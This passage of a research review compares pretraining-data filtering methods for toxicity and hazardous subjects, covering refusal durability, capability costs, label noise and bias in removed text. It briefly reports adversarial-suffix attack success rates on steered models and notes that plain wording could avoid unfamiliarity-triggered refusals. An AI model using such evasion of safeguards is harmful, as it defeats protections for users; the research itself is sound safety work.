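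They also attacked the steered models with 200 harmful prompts, each extended with text optimised to get a harmful answer. The attack succeeded on 46% of the prompts for the clean model and 38.5% for the 4chan model. With so few prompts, that difference could be due to chance. Without steering, the attack succeeded at least 80% of the time on both models.

One weakness of the design is that 4chan text is more conversational than C4 as well as more toxic, and practice with informal conversation might help a model judge tone. Wang and colleagues' Reddit experiment makes this explanation less likely, because training on harmless Reddit sentences alone did not improve recognition of toxic text. Their loss-masked model also recognised toxic text well while writing little of it, so a developer who accepts the argument for exposing a model to such text may not need to train the model to produce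 it.

Without steering, the model trained with 4chan data is considerably more toxic than the one trained only on clean data, and anyone who downloads the weights can leave the steering out. Developers who release open weights therefore have to choose between a model that is less toxic by default and one that is easier to correct.

### Harmful text and examples of a good response

Maini and colleagues report a more direct case of filtering that backfired. They scored web pages from 0 (safest) to 5 (most harmful) and trained models on different mixtures. The table breaks down the improvement from 38.8% to 20.0% that they achieved before adding warning tags. They again measured this after safety training followed by fine-tuning on mathematics. Each of the last three rows adds one kind of text to the mixture above it.

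| Pretraining text | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered pages | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten versions of pages scoring 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals based on pages scoring 4 or 5 | 25.1% |
| Plus moral education | 20.0% |

The rewritten pages keep the facts and add an explanation. In one example, a page about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent tells a child what the picture shows and why the lynching happened. For the most harmful pages, a language model wrote dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other declines, gives a reason and sometimes suggests an alternative. The moral education texts are those dialogues rewritten as articles.

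Maini and colleagues conclude that the model trained only on safe pages never learned how to respond to unsafe ones. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate this cause, because keeping only the safest pages is a very strict filter that changes the range of subjects as well as the amount of harmful text. The increase of 5 percentage points is also much smaller than the improvements from the added texts.

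The measure also mainly tests how well refusals last, so the result provides little evidence about whether a filtered model can learn to refuse. Straight after safety training, the unfiltered model and the models with the full safety mixture all complied with almost no harmful requests. Their compliance rates differed only after the mathematics training.

The improvements came from text in which somebody handles harmful material well. Training on unfiltered pages helped much less, and the resulting model still complied 38.8% of the time. So the case for including harmful content in pretraining doesn't necessarily favour keeping the original pages, because a developer could replace them with rewritten versions.

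#### Related evidence from 2026

An experiment in *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) supports the idea that examples of handling harmful text make refusals last longer. The researchers made six copies of a partly trained model with about a billion parameters and trained each on another 500 million tokens of one kind of text: ordinary web pages, web pages chosen by a different filter, writing about values and how AI should behave, safety text, mathematics, or synthetic educational material. The safety text contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft replies, and critiques or corrections of those drafts. All six then had identical instruction training, which included examples of refusals.

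At that point, the copies were within about one percentage point of each other on refusals, instruction following and general ability. The researchers then applied DPO with ordinary preference data, which tends to reduce refusals. The table shows how many percentage points the refusal rates of two of the copies fell on three sets of harmful prompts.

| Prompts | Last trained on web pages | Last trained on safety text |
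|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 |
| XSTest, unsafe prompts | 51.9 | 35.7 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 |

The other four kinds of text gave little or no protection. One of them was writing about values, so training on descriptions of good behaviour wasn't enough. The benefit also appeared when reinforcement learning replaced DPO, and in a second family of models.

This does not replicate the filtering result, because the two kinds of web page differed in how they were selected for quality, and neither filter was designed to remove harmful text. The safety text helped only when it came last in training, and the effect almost disappeared when the text was a tiny fraction of all the training up to that point. A developer with a corpus of trillions of tokens would probably need far more than 500 million tokens of safety text.

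*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also favours adding text over removing it. It describes inserting synthetic documents into an existing training mix to make models better behaved, and reports that this complements later safety training. The method doesn't obviously require the developer to filter the rest of the mix for text that might encourage bad behaviour.

### Refusing questions about a missing subject

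Rathi and Radford tested whether the models they had trained on filtered data could recognise medical questions, and found that they mostly could, despite never having learned medicine.

They first fitted linear probes to each model's activations, using about two million labelled tokens, to test how well the probes separated medical tokens from others. The probes were only slightly less accurate on the filtered models than on the unfiltered ones. Small models with token-level filtering did somewhat worse, but the gap narrowed as the models grew.

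Next, they tried to teach their chat-trained 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse health questions. They fine-tuned the models on the common health questions they had used to test medical knowledge, now paired with one-sentence refusals. They also included everyday requests from the Alpaca dataset, with the medical ones removed, and paired these with normal answers. They then tested each model on new questions from both sets, and repeated the training three times with different random seeds.

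| Filtering method | Refusals of health questions | Refusals of everyday requests |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholder substitution | About twice the unfiltered model's rate | No notable increase |
| Loss masking | Slightly below the unfiltered model's rate | No notable increase |
| Document deletion | Only slightly above its own rate for everyday requests | High |

Placeholder substitution, which removed the most medical knowledge, also gave the best control over refusals. Developers who filter hazardous subjects therefore don't seem to face the trade-off that Longpre and colleagues found for toxic language.

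The size of the advantage should be treated with caution, because the unfiltered model might catch up if its refusal training included more examples. If placeholder substitution doubled the refusal rate, the unfiltered model refused at most half of the health questions, even after being trained to refuse questions of that kind. Refusal training normally works much better than this on larger models.

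The poor result for document deletion also seems to depend on how the model has to refuse. In a second version of the experiment, the models learned to answer health questions with a single special refusal token instead of a sentence. The document-deletion model then refused few everyday requests and did only slightly worse than the unfiltered model on health questions. Placeholder substitution again did best by a wide margin, and loss masking did about as well as the unfiltered model. Deleting documents may therefore make refusals a little harder to teach, but it doesn't always produce a model that refuses everything.

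### Unfamiliar words and familiar ones

Rathi and Radford think their results are compatible with the toxicity results because the two tasks are different. A model trained with placeholder substitution has hardly ever encountered words such as "catheter" in training. To refuse medical questions, it only has to detect these unfamiliar words, without understanding them.

Toxic text, by contrast, can't be recognised from individual words. "People like you should stay away from taps" is an insult made of ordinary words, while "idiot-proof instructions" contains a rude word and is harmless. A model trained on data filtered for toxicity still sees nearly all of the removed words elsewhere. But to recognise an insult, it has to understand how people use those words against each other, and the filter has removed many of the examples.

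If this explanation is right, a filtered model should struggle to distinguish two subjects that are both missing from its training data. Rathi and Radford tested this with medical papers on neurology and on infectious disease. Probes on models with token-level filtering separated either subject from non-medical text about as well as probes on an unfiltered model, but they were much worse at separating the two subjects from each other. Probes on models trained with document deletion did better, as one would expect if the remaining documents still contain some medicine.

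This supports the explanation, though the models tested had only 61 million parameters. At that size, token-level filtering also made models worse at the simpler task of telling medical text from other text, a problem that larger models largely overcame. Larger models might also get better at telling the missing subjects apart.

The refusal results fit the unfamiliarity explanation less well. As it predicts, placeholder substitution, which hides medical words completely, worked best, and loss masking, which leaves them readable, gave no advantage over no filtering. But document deletion did worse than no filtering, even though it leaves medical words both readable and trainable in the documents it misses, so something other than unfamiliarity must be involved in that result.

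A model that refuses whatever looks unfamiliar might also refuse harmless questions about other subjects it has rarely read about, such as an obscure programming language. The experiment didn't test for this, and the everyday requests in Alpaca would seldom reveal it. Questions about biology would be a harder and more useful test, because biology lies just outside the filtered subject and shares much of its vocabulary.

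The opposite problem arises when a medical question uses everyday words. For example, the filtered models were confused by "cold" in the question about Covid. When a word has a familiar second meaning, a model has no cue that it lacks knowledge of the subject. Similarly, somebody could describe a dangerous procedure in plain language and avoid the terms that would make the model refuse, although a model that lacked the knowledge could tell them little.

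Lee and colleagues found that refusals became more selective in models that knew more of the hazardous answers, which seems to support the opposite conclusion. But all of their models had been trained on the subject, so they couldn't rely on unfamiliarity. Such models have to learn where the dangerous part begins, and more knowledge may well help with that.

A developer who filters several hazardous subjects may want a different rule for each, for instance to refuse questions about one and send questions about another to a specialist. Rathi and Radford note that filtering doesn't allow such fine control. But a separate classifier can make the distinction instead of the model. The developer already has a classifier that recognises the unwanted material from filtering the corpus, and can run it, or a version trained to separate the subjects, on users' questions and the model's replies. Welbl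 and colleagues' output filter worked this way for toxic text. A developer who also hosts the model therefore has much less reason to keep such text in pretraining just so that the model can recognise it.

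## What each method costs in general capability

Running a classifier on users' questions can make up for a model's weak recognition of toxic text, but it can't restore the good text that a filter removed from the pretraining data. How much good text a filter removes depends on how thinly the unwanted material is spread. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, and 50 of them contain 40 offending tokens apiece. Of the million tokens, 2,000 are offending and 998,000 are good.

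With perfect labels, deleting whole documents removes 50 documents and loses 48,000 good tokens, or 4.8% of the good text. Filtering only the offending spans loses no good tokens.

Real filters make mistakes, so suppose both have a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.9. The document filter catches 45 of the 50 offending documents and also deletes 15 clean ones. The token filter catches 1,800 of the 2,000 offending tokens and also flags 600 clean ones.

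| Method and labels | Good tokens lost | Offending tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| Document deletion, perfect labels | 48,000 | 0 |
| Span methods, perfect labels | 0 | 0 |
| Document deletion, imperfect labels | 58,200 | 200 |
| Span methods, imperfect labels | 600 | 200 |

Assuming the same precision for both filters favors the token filter, because only one token in 500 is offending. To reach a precision of 0.75, the token classifier must flag no more than 0.06% of good tokens, while the document classifier can flag 1.6% of clean documents. If the token classifier also flagged 1.6% of good tokens, its precision would be only about 0.1, but it would still lose just over a quarter as much good text as deletion does.

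A simple rule gives the break-even point. Let $q$ be the document filter's precision, $d$ the share of an offending document that is actually offending, and $p$ the token filter's precision. For documents of equal length, the number of good tokens lost for each offending token removed is

$$\text{deletion: } \frac{1-qd}{qd}, \qquad\qquad \text{span methods: } \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

The span method loses less good text whenever $p$ is greater than $qd$, the offending share of the deleted text. In the invented corpus, $qd$ is only 0.03. In Rathi and Radford's medical experiments it was about 0.5, because half the tokens in the documents they deleted were medical, so deletion lost about one non-medical token for each medical one. Their token classifier's F1 score of 0.894 implies a precision of at least 0.81 on its test set, which means losing at most about one non-medical token for every four medical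 ones. Span methods therefore save a lot of text when the target is scattered insults or phone numbers, and less when it is a whole subject.

### Medicine and the biology next to it

The number of tokens a filter removes doesn't show what a model can no longer do, because the remaining documents may teach the same things. Rathi and Radford measured this directly. They varied the thresholds of their token and document classifiers to remove between 3% and 50% of all tokens, then trained a 521-million-parameter model on each version of the corpus. They used loss on medical papers to measure how much medical knowledge the filter had suppressed, and loss on biology papers to measure the damage to the nearest subject they wanted to keep.

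For any given medical loss, the token-filtered models had a lower biology loss than the document-filtered models. This is the best evidence that finer filtering preserves more capability, because it compares the methods at equal suppression of medical knowledge. A comparison at a single threshold could favour whichever filter removed less.

They also tested their largest models, which have 1.8 billion parameters, on exam questions. Filtering had no visible effect on scores in MMLU's non-technical subjects, or in its technical subjects outside biology and medicine. Token-level filtering slightly lowered scores in biology. On all these retained subjects, the token-filtered models did about as well as the one trained with document deletion, so token filtering's advantage in the sweep did not carry over to exam scores. Filtering also made answers to everyday requests very slightly worse, though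 that result comes from a single run.

Glarou and Jaggi found a larger drop in capability in biology. They measured the loss on correct exam answers, which can reveal damage that multiple-choice scores don't show, because a model may assign a much lower probability to the right option and still rank it first. The table shows how much each filter raised this loss per token, compared with an unfiltered model of the same size.

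| Parameters | Biology, document deletion | Biology, placeholder substitution | Medicine, document deletion | Medicine, placeholder substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.49 | 0.80 | 1.39 | 2.39 |
| 224 million | 0.30 | 0.61 | 1.24 | 2.47 |
| 521 million | 0.40 | 0.72 | 1.37 | 2.61 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.44 | 1.01 | 1.27 | 3.04 |

At the largest size, the model trained with document deletion gave each token of a correct biology answer, on average, about 64% of the probability that the unfiltered model gave it. The model trained with placeholder substitution gave 36%. In medicine, the figures were 28% with deletion and 5% with substitution.

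Placeholder substitution raised biology loss more than the other method did at every size, but it also raised medical loss much more. The increase in biology loss was between 24% and 35% of the increase in medical loss, and at each size this percentage differed by no more than about two points between the methods. By this measure, placeholder substitution was no more selective than the other method.

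This neither contradicts the sweep nor confirms the advantage it showed, because Glarou and Jaggi did not compare the two methods at equal medical loss. Their document filter already caught almost all the medical documents. A stricter one would have removed mostly other text, so deletion might have harmed biology much more before it matched placeholder substitution on medical loss.

Placeholder substitution also made the model slightly worse outside biology. At 1.03 billion parameters, it raised the loss on ordinary web text by 0.06, while deletion lowered it by 0.02. Deletion probably helped because the model trained for the same number of steps but only on text that passed the filter, and the test uses only such text. With substitution, placeholders took up a fifth of the training text, and the model learned nothing about predicting text from those positions.

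### When the labels are wrong

Random labeling errors fall mostly on good text because there is more of it. If 5% of the token labels in the invented corpus were flipped at random, the filter would miss 100 offending tokens and remove 49,900 good ones. That is slightly more good text than document deletion would remove with perfect labels. The filter would also suppress the unwanted subject less well, as Rathi and Radford found when they flipped labels in their medical corpus.

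They also compared six versions of their token classifier, with F1 scores from 0.812 to 0.894, after setting each to flag exactly 20% of tokens. Classifiers with higher F1 scores generally made better filters, giving a higher medical loss for a given loss on other subjects. Since the filters all removed the same amount of text, the difference came from which tokens they removed.

A developer who can't improve the classifier can lower its threshold. Suppose the filter then removes 99% of medical tokens and 40% of the rest. The model sees almost no medical text but still sees most of the general text, and a large enough model can learn the other subjects from what remains. In Rathi and Radford's tests with loss masking, more aggressive filtering brought models closer to the ideal of high medical loss and low general loss as they grew. At any given size, though, it made them worse at everything,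 so a developer with poor labels needs a larger model and more training to compensate.

They conclude that even a bad classifier can make a good filter, given enough compute. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because they lowered the threshold of their best classifier, not of a bad one. A bad classifier might consistently give low scores to one branch of medicine, and the threshold would have to be very low to catch it. The largest model in this test had only 521 million parameters.

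#### Learning from rough labels

A token classifier can tolerate some errors in its training labels. Rathi and Radford had a language model label whole documents or sentences as medical or not, then gave every token the label of the text it came from. In a document about surgery, both "catheter" and "the" would count as medical. But "the" is just as common in documents about tax law, so a classifier trained on many documents can learn that "catheter" is a strong sign of medicine and "the" is not. Filters based on these classifiers were only marginally worse than a filter whose classifier was trained on token labels, though the gap grew with model size.

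In a second test, the researchers trained a weak classifier on the activations of two 13-million-parameter models and had it label new text. They then used those labels to train a stronger classifier based on the 224-million-parameter models. The stronger classifier was more accurate than the weak one at classifying tokens, but consistently less accurate at classifying documents.

When nobody can supply reliable labels in bulk, a developer who starts with a mediocre token classifier may be able to use it to train a better one, while a document classifier would probably need better labels first. Part of the difference may be that each document provides only one document label but many token labels, so random mistakes have more chance to cancel out at the token level. The test covers only medicine, where single words reveal a lot about the topic. The results might differ for toxicity, where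 the same word can be an insult in one sentence and harmless in the next.

### What a false alarm costs

The damage from flagging a harmless word depends on the method. With span removal or placeholder substitution, the model can neither learn to predict the word nor use it to predict what follows. With loss masking, the model can't learn to predict the word but can still use it as context. With a control token, the model learns the word but associates it with the label BAD. Unlikelihood loss does the most damage because it trains the model not to predict a correct word, which is why Wang and colleagues applied it only to definitely toxic sentences.

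In Tyagi and colleagues' coding experiments, models trained with loss masking still generally became less capable as the filter masked more harmless tokens. A developer can estimate how many harmless tokens the filter will mask by running it on a small labelled sample before training. The researchers' estimates had a correlation above 0.95 with the share of harmless tokens masked in the full training data.

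The researchers also compared Surprise Masking with random loss masking at similar levels of capability. After ordinary pretraining, a model displayed users' coding quirks in 32% of test tasks. Surprise Masking reduced this to between 4% and 8%, while random masking reduced it only to 14% or 15%. More accurate selection therefore suppressed the quirks more for the same loss of ability.

### Whose text the filter removes

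Toxicity filters wrongly flag some kinds of text more often than others. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, the web corpus that DeepMind later filtered for toxicity. C4's developers had deleted every page containing any word on a blocklist. The list, which includes "sex", was first compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting rude completions.

Dodge and colleagues rebuilt the corpus without this step and found that the word list had removed about 30 million of 395 million documents (8%), but 42 billion of 198 billion tokens (21%). The deleted pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430. A long page has more chances to include a listed word, so deleting a document for any match removes a disproportionate share of long text.

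Researchers sorted a sample of 100,000 deleted pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Sixteen groups, containing 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine, law and politics. Mentions of sexual orientation were more likely to be on deleted pages than mentions of race or ethnicity. The researchers read 50 deleted pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and judged 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating.

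The blocklist also removed some varieties of English at much higher rates than others. It deleted 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. These labels are rough because they come from a model trained on tweets and census data, not web pages. The blocklist is only part of the reason these dialects are scarce. African American English made up 0.07% of the finished corpus, and based on the deletion rate, it would have made up only about 0.11% without the blocklist.

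Losing such text could make a model worse at handling it, though Dodge and colleagues did not train models to check. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) provides related evidence. It tested several ways of detoxifying an already trained GPT-2 model, including fine-tuning on non-toxic comments and steering the output with a toxicity classifier. On non-toxic tweets, one steering method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 for White-aligned English and by 4.3 for tweets that mentioned minority identities. The original model's perplexity was already about three times as high on African American English as on White-aligned English. Another method, at its strongest setting, raised that ratio to almost 400.

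Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labelled comments that all these methods rely on. Annotators who don't know African American English often mistake it for abuse. Much real abuse is also aimed at minorities, so words for those groups become associated with toxicity. A pretraining filter built on similar labels would have the same faults, but the effect could be much larger or smaller, because these experiments altered an already trained model and some of the settings were extreme.

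#### More recent audits

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and related data, and found that developers had become less open about how they filter. They then ran seven filters on pages from a 2024 web crawl and counted how often each removed a mention of a named person. They grouped the people by gender and as either Western or "post-colonial", meaning from a formerly colonised country or minority. The table shows four of the filters.

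| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| *Dolma*'s hate-speech classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |

The word list and *Dolma*'s classifier removed text about women about two or three times as often as text about men from the same group, while Perspective API showed almost no difference. Some of the gap reflects the filters' purpose, since the occupation removed most often among Western women was pornographic actor. The quality filter removed far more text than these filters and affected men more than women. It also kept about 90% of the sentences that the others had flagged as harmful, so it could not replace a toxicity filter.

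A follow-up audit in June 2026 by Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, examined groups as well as named people by running four pretraining filters on individual sentences. C4's word list flagged 76.8% of sentences with transgender mentions and 48.5% with cisgender mentions. The rates were 61.4% for women, 47.3% for men and 99.3% for Central Americans. A list of slurs flagged a smaller share of transgender mentions (3.5%) than cisgender ones (5.7%).

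Stranisci and colleagues calculated these percentages only for sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so the word list did not remove three quarters of all transgender mentions on the web. The percentages mainly show how much of the flagging each filter was responsible for. For example, *Dolma*'s classifier flagged only 8.1% of the Central American sentences. A developer's choice of filter can therefore affect a group more than the decision to filter at all.

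Two linguistics students also judged 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter had flagged, or nearly eight for each one they would have removed. This suggests that the filters may remove many acceptable sentences, but it isn't a reliable estimate of their normal precision, because the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed, and the students' agreement with each other was only moderate.

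### Smaller cuts and hidden losses

Span methods should reduce this harm. If a long article about same-sex marriage contains a single listed word, C4's rule deletes the article, while a span method keeps nearly all of it. The model still learns about the subject and how its author writes. Span methods help less with a short post in African American English, because a classifier that mistakes the dialect for abuse may flag every sentence.

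A span filter may remove exactly the words that a group of people needs the model to know. If a token classifier often flagged "lesbian", placeholder substitution would keep the articles but hide the word, so users would type a word the model had rarely read. Rathi and Radford found that models trained this way were easy to teach to refuse questions containing unfamiliar medical terms. The same unfamiliarity could make a model refuse harmless questions about a group of people, though these studies didn't test that.

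Loss masking would let the model read the word and the dialect, so it should better understand users who write that way. It might still avoid the word in its own answers, much as Wang and colleagues' model described authors without naming them. With a control token, the model still learns both to read and to write this language, but if the classifier mistakenly marks the dialect as BAD, asking for GOOD text would steer the model away from it. Xu and colleagues expect models trained on labelled text to have this bias.

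The smaller losses are also harder to find. Dodge and colleagues could count the missing pages because they had the corpus with and without the blocklist. After sentence cutting, the number of documents barely changes and the text has no visible gaps. Loss masking and control tokens leave every word in place, and only the mask or the labels show which words the filter flagged. Outsiders can check for bias only if the developer publishes the filter's decisions or the original text. Stranisci and colleagues recommend that developers release their word lists with figures on how often the lists flag each group. Such figures would be just as useful for a token classifier.
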